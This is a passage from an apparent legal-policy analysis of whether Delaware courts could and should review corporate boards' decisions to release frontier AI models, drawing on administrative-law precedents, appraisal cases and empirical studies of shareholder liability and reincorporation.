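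Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but warned that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He thought judges with opposing views would reach plausible but simplistic conclusions about technical data. In his view, judges would do more good by making agencies follow procedures that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public.

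Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges have to learn enough about a subject to tell whether an agency is being irrational. They already did this in patent cases. He thought judges should uphold decisions they disagree with, but that a court that approved a decision without understanding it would be lending its authority to a "charade".

The case contains evidence for both judges' views. The majority went through the lead studies one by one in appendices to its opinion. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with a high lead content for 23 hours a day, and the lead in their blood nearly doubled in 18 weeks. The companies objected that it had still not reached the level at which doctors worry. The majority replied that they were in effect complaining that the experiment had stopped before it poisoned anyone. The companies also relied on a study of London taxi drivers that found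 no difference in blood lead between day and night shifts. A judge without training in toxicology can see the flaw in that study, because its researchers assumed that day drivers breathed more lead without measuring the lead in the air.

However, the dissenting judges reviewed the same research and found too little evidence to support the rule, which is the kind of split Bazelon feared. The majority also had help from EPA's scientists, who had already identified the weakness in the taxi study, so the judges only had to decide whether the criticism made sense. In a suit against a developer's board, the best-informed scientists would often work for the developer.

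Leventhal had the better argument, because a court cannot recognize an empty procedure without looking at what it produced. But Bazelon's warning is a good reason for judges to intervene only when they can explain the flaw in plain language, as they could with the taxi study.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach two years later in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a nuclear regulator for making a rule about radioactive waste without letting opponents cross-examine its witnesses. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that courts generally cannot require more procedure than Congress did. They reasoned that agencies would otherwise protect themselves by holding something like a full trial over every rule.

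The justices also accused the lower court of "Monday morning quarterbacking" because it had judged the regulator's choice of procedures by the record those procedures eventually produced, not by what the regulator knew when it chose them. Reviews of process can therefore also be distorted by hindsight. After a cyberattack, a judge can easily think of one more meeting or test that would have revealed the danger. Courts can guard against this by considering only what directors knew when they made the decision, as the majority did in *Van Gorkom* when it looked at what Trans Union's directors knew on the Saturday they voted. In *Citigroup*, the court was similarly wary of using hindsight to judge decisions about business risk.

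Leventhal's approach lasted longer. According to the D.C. Bar, by the time of *Vermont Yankee* he had helped establish that agencies must disclose the data behind a rule and respond to significant comments. Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show how far courts can examine the substance of an agency's decision in this kind of review.

The earlier one concerned the same nuclear waste. The regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak. O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The regulator won partly because the subject was difficult, but also because it had disclosed that water might enter the storage site and its staff had modeled what would happen if it did. It had also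 balanced the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before workers sealed the site.

Eighteen days later, the court ruled against the federal agency for car safety. The agency had repealed a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it had once estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts, and drivers could easily detach most of these permanently. The agency concluded that the rule might do little for safety, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

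White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges can apply the test without deciding how well airbags work. They could apply it equally well to a board that approved a model as below a threshold when the company's own results showed it was above.

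### Why boards are not agencies

A Delaware judge could not simply adopt the *State Farm* test for model releases. Federal agencies must announce a proposed rule, invite comments and publish their reasons. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce 2026) traces the modern form of that duty mainly to the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that sets out these steps. Delaware has no such statute for product launches. Bolinder (2026) adds that a court reviewing an agency must first decide whether Congress gave the agency the power to act. A board rarely faces that question over a product, because Delaware law gives it general authority to manage the company.

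The biggest practical difference is in how courts treat reasons that lawyers think of later. Under *State Farm*, a court cannot uphold a rule for a reason the agency did not give. The business judgment rule protects a decision that a judge can attribute to "any rational business purpose", a phrase Stein quotes from *Unocal*. A developer's lawyers therefore have much more freedom to explain a release after the fact.

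Agencies once had similar freedom. Pierce describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an agency's decision because its lawyer offered a plausible theory, without requiring findings or evidence. He thinks the present justices could make a good textual argument for returning to that test, though they still relied on the stricter duty in 2025. If Delaware adopted the stricter duty, federal courts might later abandon it.

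In one respect, boards deserve less deference than agencies. O'Connor deferred to the nuclear regulator because it was making predictions within its own field of expertise. A developer's directors may know little about testing models, and their company profits if they find a model safe. Their business experience is a good reason to trust their estimate of what a month's delay would cost, but a weak reason to trust their view that trying each attack once was enough.

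### Expert evidence in Chancery

The Court of Chancery's most comparable experience with disputed technical evidence comes from appraisal cases. Stockholders who oppose a merger can ask the court to determine the fair value of their shares and order the company to pay it. Each side hires a finance expert to forecast the company's cash flows and estimate what they are worth today.

Small disagreements about the discount rate and growth rate can change a valuation a great deal. In the simplest model, a share's value is next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With $1 of cash, a 10% discount rate and 3% growth, the share is worth $14.29. Changing the discount rate to 9% and growth to 4% raises the value to $20.

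Dell's founder and an investment firm bought the computer company in 2013 for $13.75 a share. In the appraisal case that followed, the stockholders' expert valued the shares at $28.61 and the company's expert valued them at $12.68, though both were distinguished scholars using similar methods. Vice Chancellor Laster worked through their assumptions and settled on $17.62. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2017 because he had given no weight to the market price or the deal price.

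Earlier that year, in a case about the lender DFC Global, the same court had declined to presume that the deal price is always right, but held that the trial judge had not justified giving that price only a third of the weight. It went further in 2019 in a case about Aruba Networks, which Hewlett-Packard had bought for $24.67 a share. Laster had awarded $17.13, the average market price before news of the deal. The Supreme Court replaced this with $19.10, the deal price minus the savings the buyer expected from combining the companies.

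These cases show that Chancery judges can master difficult expert evidence, but that the Delaware Supreme Court became wary of letting them choose between experts. It preferred the price from a well-run sale, in which buyers with access to the company's information had risked their own money. No market sets a price for the chance that a model release causes a catastrophe, and a tester who underestimates that chance does not pay for the damage. A judge would have to go back to comparing experts, which the Supreme Court has tried to reduce.

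Delaware does not generally hold expert directors to a higher duty of care, but a judge can treat their expertise as evidence that they understood a problem. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a telephone company's controlling stockholder bought out the other owners for $10.25 a share, though the court valued the shares at $38.05. As Stein recounts, the court found that a director with specialized financial expertise had the guilty state of mind needed for disloyalty, while most of the other directors did not. Similarly, a director who had spent years testing AI models would struggle to convince a judge that the one-try method had seemed adequate.

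### Unsettled standards

Judges would also have to decide how closely to review a board's decision, and the standards between the business judgment rule and entire fairness are unstable. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Coster* that a board's share sale could still be improper even after passing entire fairness review. It sent the case back for a closer look at the directors' motives, and two years later it made that inquiry part of *Unocal* review.

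Stein and Laster disagree about what the intermediate tests do. Laster treats *Unocal* and *Revlon* as the same test of reasonableness. Stein thinks *Revlon* decides a case, while *Unocal* only determines which test comes next. On his reading, a board that fails *Unocal* must still prove entire fairness, which is hard to apply to a product launch.

Stein finds similar confusion in the other standards and would keep *Unocal*. He wants judges to say whether they are deferring to a board on its facts, its motives or its choice of action, because trusting it on one does not require trusting it on the others. A judge following this advice could accept the safety staff's measurements, question why the directors hurried, and leave the choice of action to the board.

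This would make opinions more useful to other boards, but the categories are harder to separate in practice. When directors who want to beat a rival decide that 47% is safely below 50%, their motive may have shaped their view of the facts.

### Help from experts

Each side in a lawsuit can hire its own AI experts. The experts would question each other's methods, and the judge might learn about the one-try problem that way. But *Dell* shows how widely paid experts can disagree even in a mature field, and independent experts on frontier models are scarce.

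Delaware's rules of evidence also let a judge appoint a neutral expert. This would work best for explaining how a test works or checking a calculation, and less well for deciding whether a model was too dangerous, because the judge's choice of expert would in effect decide the outcome.

Reports that outside evaluators wrote before the release would usually be more useful than either, because the evaluators did not know whether a disaster would follow and were not writing for a lawsuit. If an evaluator had warned that one try per attack was too few, the judge would not have to find the flaw alone and could ask what the directors did about the warning. The evaluator's independence would still matter, since a developer can choose a friendly evaluator or allow too little time and access.

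Unlike in most corporate disputes, an expert in an AI case can rerun the test if the developer has kept a copy of the model. The expert would have to use only tools and methods available at the time of the vote, so that the board is not judged in hindsight. Even then, the new result would show only what the board could have learned, and the court would still have to decide whether failing to learn it was grossly negligent.

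### What a judge could decide

The table applies these points to the invented release.

| Question | Main evidence | Could a judge answer it well? |
|---|---|---|
| Did management give the directors the score and the margin of error? | Slides and minutes | Yes |
| Did the head of safety's objection reach them? | Emails and testimony | Yes |
| Did someone cut the testing short, and why? | The original test plan, emails | Yes |
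| Did the test follow the company's own safety framework? | The framework and the test report | Usually, with an expert to explain the terms |
| Could the test have detected the danger? | Outside evaluators' reports, expert testimony | Only if the flaw is glaring |
| Was 50% the right threshold? | Disputed forecasts | No |
| Were the benefits of release worth the risk? | Disputed forecasts and values | No |

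The questions a judge can answer with confidence are mostly about people, such as who knew what and when, and Chancery judges have plenty of practice at answering them. The Boeing decisions depended on such questions rather than on aircraft design.

A judge can readily find that staff planned six weeks of testing and got two, but whether two weeks were enough is a technical question that is harder for a judge to answer. The reason testing stopped may be more revealing. The short schedule means little if the safety team stopped because further tests were no longer changing the result. But if the chief executive stopped the tests after the scores began to rise, a judge can draw an inference without technical expertise.

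A judge likewise has no sound basis for saying that a 50% threshold was too high or too low. But if the model had scored 56% and the board had raised the threshold to 60% the next day, the judge could ask the directors what new information had led them to change it.

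## Would the threat of liability improve safety decisions or discourage good ones?

Stricter review would affect many more boards than the few that stockholders sue, because lawyers would advise other directors to avoid whatever got those boards into trouble. Supporters hope this would lead to better testing and franker discussion. Critics fear that boards would hold back useful models, able people would refuse to become directors, staff would stop putting concerns in writing, and companies would produce impressive paperwork without improving safety. There is some evidence on each of these fears, but almost none comes from AI companies.

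### What followed *Van Gorkom*

The closest thing to a test of stricter review came in January 1985, when the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for gross negligence. Because few people had expected the ruling and it bound only Delaware corporations, *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring* (Grinstein and Rossi, 2014) could compare the share prices of Delaware companies with those of similar companies incorporated elsewhere.

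The effect depended on the industry. Over the 10 days from the announcement, Delaware companies in fast-growing industries lost 2.1% relative to their matches, while those in slow-growing industries gained 1.4%. Grinstein and Rossi suggest that mature companies with few good investments tend to overspend, so their stockholders benefit from a more cautious board, but that in a growing industry the same caution makes a company miss opportunities. Over the next year, the Delaware companies in slow-growing industries did cut investment and acquisitions. Those in fast-growing industries did not, though they raised less capital.

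The pattern reversed in 1986, when Delaware let companies exculpate their directors. In the two months around the new law, fast-growing Delaware companies gained about 1% and slow-growing ones lost about 3.5%. This second result is less reliable, because news of a bill spreads gradually and many other events can move share prices in two months.

Frontier developers are extreme examples of fast-growing businesses, so this study supports the fear that liability would make their boards too cautious. But share prices reflect only what stockholders expect to gain or lose. If the danger from a company's models falls mostly on outsiders, a cautious board can lower the share price and still leave society better off.

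Insurance for directors became scarce and expensive in the mid-1980s, and commentators have often blamed *Van Gorkom*, a Delaware merger case. The ruling probably made insurers more nervous, but it cannot fully explain the shortage. Donelson, Tori and Yust (2019), in *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market*, note that lawsuits had already risen sharply in the early 1980s. Doctors, cities and day-care centers also struggled to buy liability insurance in those years, for reasons unrelated to *Van Gorkom*.

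The case has a clearer link to the exculpation statute. According to Grinstein and Rossi, lawmakers worried that capable people would no longer serve as directors. Grinstein and Rossi find no sign that directors left in large numbers, since board size and director pay did not change after the ruling. But the statute followed within 18 months, so nobody knows what would have happened if the liability had lasted.

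### Boards that become too cautious

Directors may be sued for approving a disastrous release but are rarely sued for delaying a useful model, partly because nobody can identify the patients or businesses it would have helped. They also receive only a small share of the profits from a successful launch. They may therefore ask for another month of tests even when they expect the tests to find nothing.

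Lin, Liu and Manso looked for this kind of caution in research spending in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2018). Twenty-three states passed universal demand laws between 1989 and 2005. These laws require stockholders to ask the board to sue before they bring any derivative suit, even if asking would be futile. Delaware never adopted one.

Lin and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much companies changed after their state adopted a law, then subtracted the change over the same period at companies incorporated in other states. Their data covered 4,526 public companies from 1976 to 2006. After the laws passed:

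- Research spending rose by about 1% of a company's assets, or 12.6% of the average level.
- Patents that drew mainly on knowledge new to the company rose by 9.7% to 11.7%.
- Patents in technologies the company had never worked in before rose by 6.6% to 7.4%.
- The total number of patents did not change significantly.

Companies thus seem to have become more adventurous when laws made it harder for stockholders to sue. The effect was much larger in industries with volatile share prices, where lawsuits are more common. Similarly, Chu and Zhao (2015), in *The Dark Side of Shareholder Litigation*, found that companies made better acquisitions after the laws passed.

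This evidence assumes that the laws reduced lawsuits. Lin and colleagues estimated a drop of 17.9% to 21.5% in derivative suits, but their records began in 2000, and only five states adopted the laws from then on. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Toynbee (2021) used a larger count of suits from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant effect. Derivative suits in the adopting states were rare both before and after the laws. Toynbee's data also miss the earliest adoptions, so they do not prove that the laws had no effect, but they are a good reason to doubt the more than 20 studies that rely on these laws, including those that favor liability.

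Even if liability makes boards more cautious, the effect of a delay depends on how the company uses the time. In the earlier example of a $500 billion developer, early release earned the company $2 billion and carried a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose the company can wait and run more tests. It would give up the $2 billion, and customers would lose another $1 billion because they get the model later.

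| Share of the danger that the tests remove | Expected result for stockholders | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loss of $1.98 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
| 30% | Loss of $1.85 billion | No gain or loss |
| 60% | Loss of $1.7 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

Delaying a release for safety tests hurts stockholders. It helps the public if the tests are good but hurts the public too if they are weak. When the tests are good, a delay that looks too cautious judged by the share price may be about right for society. Waiting can also cost much more than $1 billion. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as criminals, and hospitals that wait months for it stay exposed to attackers who have other tools.

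Defenders of review can also argue that developers that delay a release already lose ground to competitors, so some fear of liability might only offset the pressure to launch. That depends on how strong each pressure is, and nobody has measured either at a frontier developer. In Delaware, chief executives should feel any such fear more than directors do, because exculpation protects directors more fully.

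### Evidence that liability prevents harm

Shareholder suits may also make companies safer. The Conversation's *Sue me if you can* examines more than 30 years of data on product recalls. Companies under universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue, were about 30% less likely to announce a recall than other companies, and when they did, they waited about 50% longer. Better products did not explain the difference. A recall resembles a developer's decision to restrict a model after criminals begin misusing it, because in both cases managers must admit a problem and give up sales.

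The most relevant study for release decisions is about executives. In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens* that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. In *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021) compared injury rates at workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with rates at similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. In the two years after the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others. The decline was larger where the executives responsible for risk did not sit on the board. One would expect this if the ruling caused the decline, because executives on the board already owed these duties as directors. The study does not depend on universal demand laws, so Toynbee's criticism does not apply.

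At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides on releases, so a similar effect on officers could matter more than anything courts do to directors. But a factory executive who starts to worry about liability can enforce safety rules that already prevent injuries, whereas no developer has an equally proven way to prevent the misuse of a new model.

Research on pollution and social responsibility is much less consistent. Ahmed and Mertzanis (2025), in *Litigation pressure and pollution*, estimate that greenhouse gas emissions were 48% higher after universal demand laws made suits harder. Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions*, find that carbon emissions fell by 19% after the same laws. Studies of companies' social responsibility scores also disagree. Freund, Nguyen and Phan (2023), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate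 Social Responsibility*, find that scores fell when suing became harder, based partly on a federal appeals court ruling that restricted securities suits. *Does shareholder litigation risk promote or hinder corporate social responsibility?* also uses a ruling from that court, but reports that scores rose.

These contradictions suggest that the results depend heavily on the choice of companies, years and statistical controls. Stockholders also have no consistent interest in reducing pollution, because they benefit both when a company avoids a fine and when it saves money by polluting legally. The threat of their lawsuits could therefore raise or lower emissions.

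### Nevada's experiment

In 2001 Nevada reduced liability much more directly. By default, its directors and officers no longer owed damages for breaching their duties unless the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. The change applied immediately and did not require stockholders' approval (*Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting*, 2021), so existing Nevada companies received the protection whether or not they wanted it.

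Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that after the change these companies lost value, had worse operating performance, and more often had to correct errors in their published accounts. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to have to restate their results.

Barzuza and Smith find evidence that Nevada's law may have attracted companies that were already careless with their accounts, and weaker evidence that the law itself encouraged aggressive accounting. They find no clear effect on what companies were worth. Eldar (2018), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, concludes that Nevada law does not harm stockholders of the companies that choose it, particularly small ones. Small companies may save more on legal costs than they lose through weaker discipline.

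The Nevada evidence bears more on how honestly companies report than on how much risk they take. If weaker liability leads to more errors in audited accounts, it might also lead to more errors in safety reports, which outsiders check much less thoroughly. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that removing liability altogether would have drawbacks even for an innovative company.

### Would able directors refuse to serve?

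Outside directors have a lot to lose from a lawsuit and are paid only modestly for taking that risk. The wealthiest and most reputable might be the first to decline a board seat at a risky company.

Donelson, Tori and Yust tested this after a 2017 Delaware ruling, *Investors Bancorp*, made it harder to dismiss suits over directors' own pay. Riskier Delaware companies, which had more reason to worry, responded by adding independent members with better qualifications to the committees that set pay. Less risky companies cut directors' pay. Neither response suggests a shortage of willing directors. But the ruling exposed directors only to the loss of excessive pay, which is much less frightening than being held partly responsible for a cyberattack.

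Share prices of the riskier Delaware companies fell after the ruling. Other studies find that reducing liability also lowers companies' value, so Donelson, Tori and Yust infer that there is an optimal level of liability and that moving away from it in either direction hurts stockholders. That is possible, but investors may simply dislike surprises in the law.

Fear of liability could make it especially hard for frontier developers to recruit expert directors, because few people understand their models well enough to question management, and many of those people work for a competitor. If three refuse, a developer may have nobody left to ask, while a railcar company can choose among thousands of retired executives. A statute that let courts delay a release but not award damages would deter these experts less, because an order to delay might embarrass directors but would not put their personal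 assets at risk.

Damage to directors' reputations is a poor substitute for court review. *Director Reputation Effects of Environmental and Social Failures* (2023) finds that outside directors are more likely to leave after such failures, mainly when the failure hurts the company's value. Directors therefore have little reason to fear for their seats if a failure harms the public but not the stockholders. Members of the responsible committee were no more likely to leave than their colleagues, which should reassure an expert who is thinking of joining a safety committee.

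### Concerns that nobody writes down

An email saying "we are not ready to release this" could become a stockholder's best evidence in a lawsuit. A head of safety who knows this might call the chief executive instead, and the company's lawyers might prefer that. But a spoken warning would be easier to forget and less likely to reach the directors.

Some research on what companies tell investors fits this fear. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more after universal demand laws made suits harder. Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found fewer sudden collapses in share prices after these laws, and link this to managers hoarding less bad news. But Toynbee also tested voluntary disclosure and found that the results changed with small adjustments to the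 method.

After the *Gantler* ruling, chief financial officers who did not sit on the board seem to have begun disclosing bad news sooner and speaking more cautiously, according to earlier research described by Shen and colleagues. No study appears to have measured whether engineers write fewer warnings when their company faces a greater risk of lawsuits.

These results may differ because the laws create different incentives. If directors are liable only for what they knew, they are safer knowing less. But if an executive is liable for failing to pass on a warning, the best defense is a written record of passing it on. In the version of the invented case where the objection goes unheard, an officer's duty to report red flags gives the chief executive a reason to forward the head of safety's request.

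Directors who respond to warnings also benefit from a full record, as Boeing's did in 2026. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, adds that good board documents can persuade stockholders' lawyers not to sue. This gives companies that handle their problems well a strong reason to keep records, but it gives less reason to a board that expects to read a warning and launch anyway.

SB 21's limits on inspecting company records could make the problem worse inside frontier developers. Stockholders can usually obtain the slides shown to directors but rarely emails, so an executive who fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep a safety concern in an email and off the slides. California's SB 53 counters this incentive by requiring quarterly safety reports to directors, which is more dependable than relying on executives to create evidence against themselves.

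### Paper compliance and the effect of *Marchand*

A board can document a discussion much more easily than it can make a model safer. Lawyers can draft minutes that record searching questions, and consultants can supply a long report on a test that was too easy. Preparing for board meetings might also take managers' time away from safeguards.

This worry has precedent. For decades, American law has relied on independent directors to monitor management, but *The Elusive Monitoring Function* (2018) concludes that requiring a certain number of them has only created an illusion of monitoring. Requiring every developer to have a safety committee could have the same result if the members lacked time, staff or expertise.

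Only one study appears to have measured what boards did after *Marchand*, the 2019 ruling on Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Governance by litigation* (2026), compares Delaware companies with others before and after the ruling. It uses ratings of environmental, social and governance performance, and a standard classification of which issues matter most in each industry. After the ruling, Delaware companies improved on the issues central to their business but showed little comparable improvement on others. They also became more likely to create board committees to oversee these subjects.

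Most of the improvement came from stronger management systems rather than from changes in the companies' exposure to risk. Better paperwork alone could also have raised the ratings. Chen's finding that toxic pollution fell is therefore more important than the new committees, because paperwork alone cannot reduce emissions. Many investors were also pressing companies about these issues around 2019, but that pressure would explain the results only if it affected Delaware companies more and focused on the issues central to each business.

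In the workplace study, injuries fell more at companies that already had a company-wide risk management system when *Gantler* was decided. The ruling may have led executives to use procedures they had previously neglected. If so, a safety framework that exists mainly on paper could still become useful once someone faces liability for ignoring it.

### How far these results apply to frontier developers

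Most of these studies average over hundreds or thousands of companies. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their boards could respond very differently. Anthropic's founders and Meta's controlling stockholder face different pressures from the managers of a typical listed company with no dominant owner.

The studies that found improvements also measured fairly common events, such as injuries and recalls. Executives learn from these events, and researchers can count them. A catastrophe caused by a model might happen once or never, so it could be impossible to tell whether a board's extra precautions reduced the risk or wasted billions of dollars.

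Changes in legal standards may also have less effect than lawyers on either side expect. *Barking without Biting* (2024) studied takeovers after *Corwin*, the 2015 decision that made it much easier for directors to defeat a suit if stockholders had approved the deal. It found only small changes in how companies handled these sales and no difference in trends between Delaware and other states.

The evidence most relevant to AI suggests that liability works best when it applies to the person who controls a known precaution, as the officers in the *Gantler* study did. This supports holding a chief executive liable for hiding a safety objection. There is much less support for holding directors liable for a forecast that turned out badly. That liability could discourage useful releases and would not help the next board forecast better.

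### Leaving Delaware

A company that dislikes Delaware's review can incorporate elsewhere. *Corporate Flight from Delaware* (2026), by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, lists Tesla, Dropbox, Coinbase and Tripadvisor among the companies that have chosen other states. The report attributes these choices to unpredictable rulings.

Some AI developers never incorporated in Delaware. xAI was incorporated in Nevada in 2023, before its merger with Texas-based SpaceX. Microsoft, which trains its own models, is a Washington corporation. Delaware's fiduciary law does not apply to foreign developers such as France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

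Nevada offers directors the most protection. Barzuza (2026) explains in *Nevada v. Delaware* that Nevada exculpates directors for many breaches of loyalty as well as for carelessness, and that its courts apply the business judgment rule instead of *Unocal* and *Revlon*. In one case under Nevada law, two executives signed each other's pay contracts for 10 years and raised their combined stake in the company from 5% to 50%. The judge found that they had "milked" the company but dismissed the claim, because the stockholders had not alleged specific facts showing intentional wrongdoing.

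Nevada's defenders reject Barzuza's account. The state's secretary of state argues that most disloyal acts are intentional, so directors remain liable for them. The Nevada law firm McDonald Carano adds, in its *Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article Nevada v. Delaware*, that Delaware's closer oversight through litigation imposes costs on companies, and that neither state's approach is simply right or wrong. The point about costs is fair, but Barzuza's example shows how much self-dealing can escape review when stockholders must prove intent.

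Texas lets companies adopt Nevada's broader exculpation if they choose to, in addition to the minimum stake they can require for derivative suits.

In the variant of the invented case where the directors release a model knowing that they are breaking California law, moving to Nevada would not legally excuse them, because Nevada's exculpation does not cover knowing violations. But stockholders would have difficulty proving that the directors knew, since according to Barzuza they have no right to see board minutes in Nevada. A well-known suit against the directors of Wynn Resorts survived there only because a public fight among insiders had put the necessary facts in the press. AI companies have also had such fights, but stockholders cannot count on one.

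Stricter review of model releases would probably make some companies more likely to leave Delaware. *Maffei v. Palkon* has already made moving easier. A move still requires a stockholder vote, but Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve one for Meta. Companies can also press for weaker rules by threatening to leave. Barzuza sees SB 21 as a response to this pressure and describes how Nevada then extended its exculpation to controlling stockholders. The law firm Skadden thinks the 2026 Boeing dismissal is especially significant because other states are telling companies that Delaware is too hard on directors.

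Court review of safety decisions might not be enough by itself to make a developer leave Delaware. State AI laws and ordinary tort law would still apply wherever the company was incorporated, and moving would not by itself end OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. A developer that left immediately after a court questioned its safety decisions could also alarm its employees, customers and regulators. Companies would be most likely to leave if their founders already had other reasons to, such as a dispute over pay or voting control.

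Barzuza proposes that Congress make Delaware's fiduciary duties, standards of review and limits on exculpation a minimum for every state. This would stop American developers from avoiding those rules by reincorporating in Nevada or Texas, but it wouldn't cover foreign rivals. Barzuza also suggests requiring approval from a majority of the minority stockholders before a company can move, which would prevent a controlling founder from deciding alone. Minority stockholders might still vote to leave if they expected stricter review to delay profitable releases.
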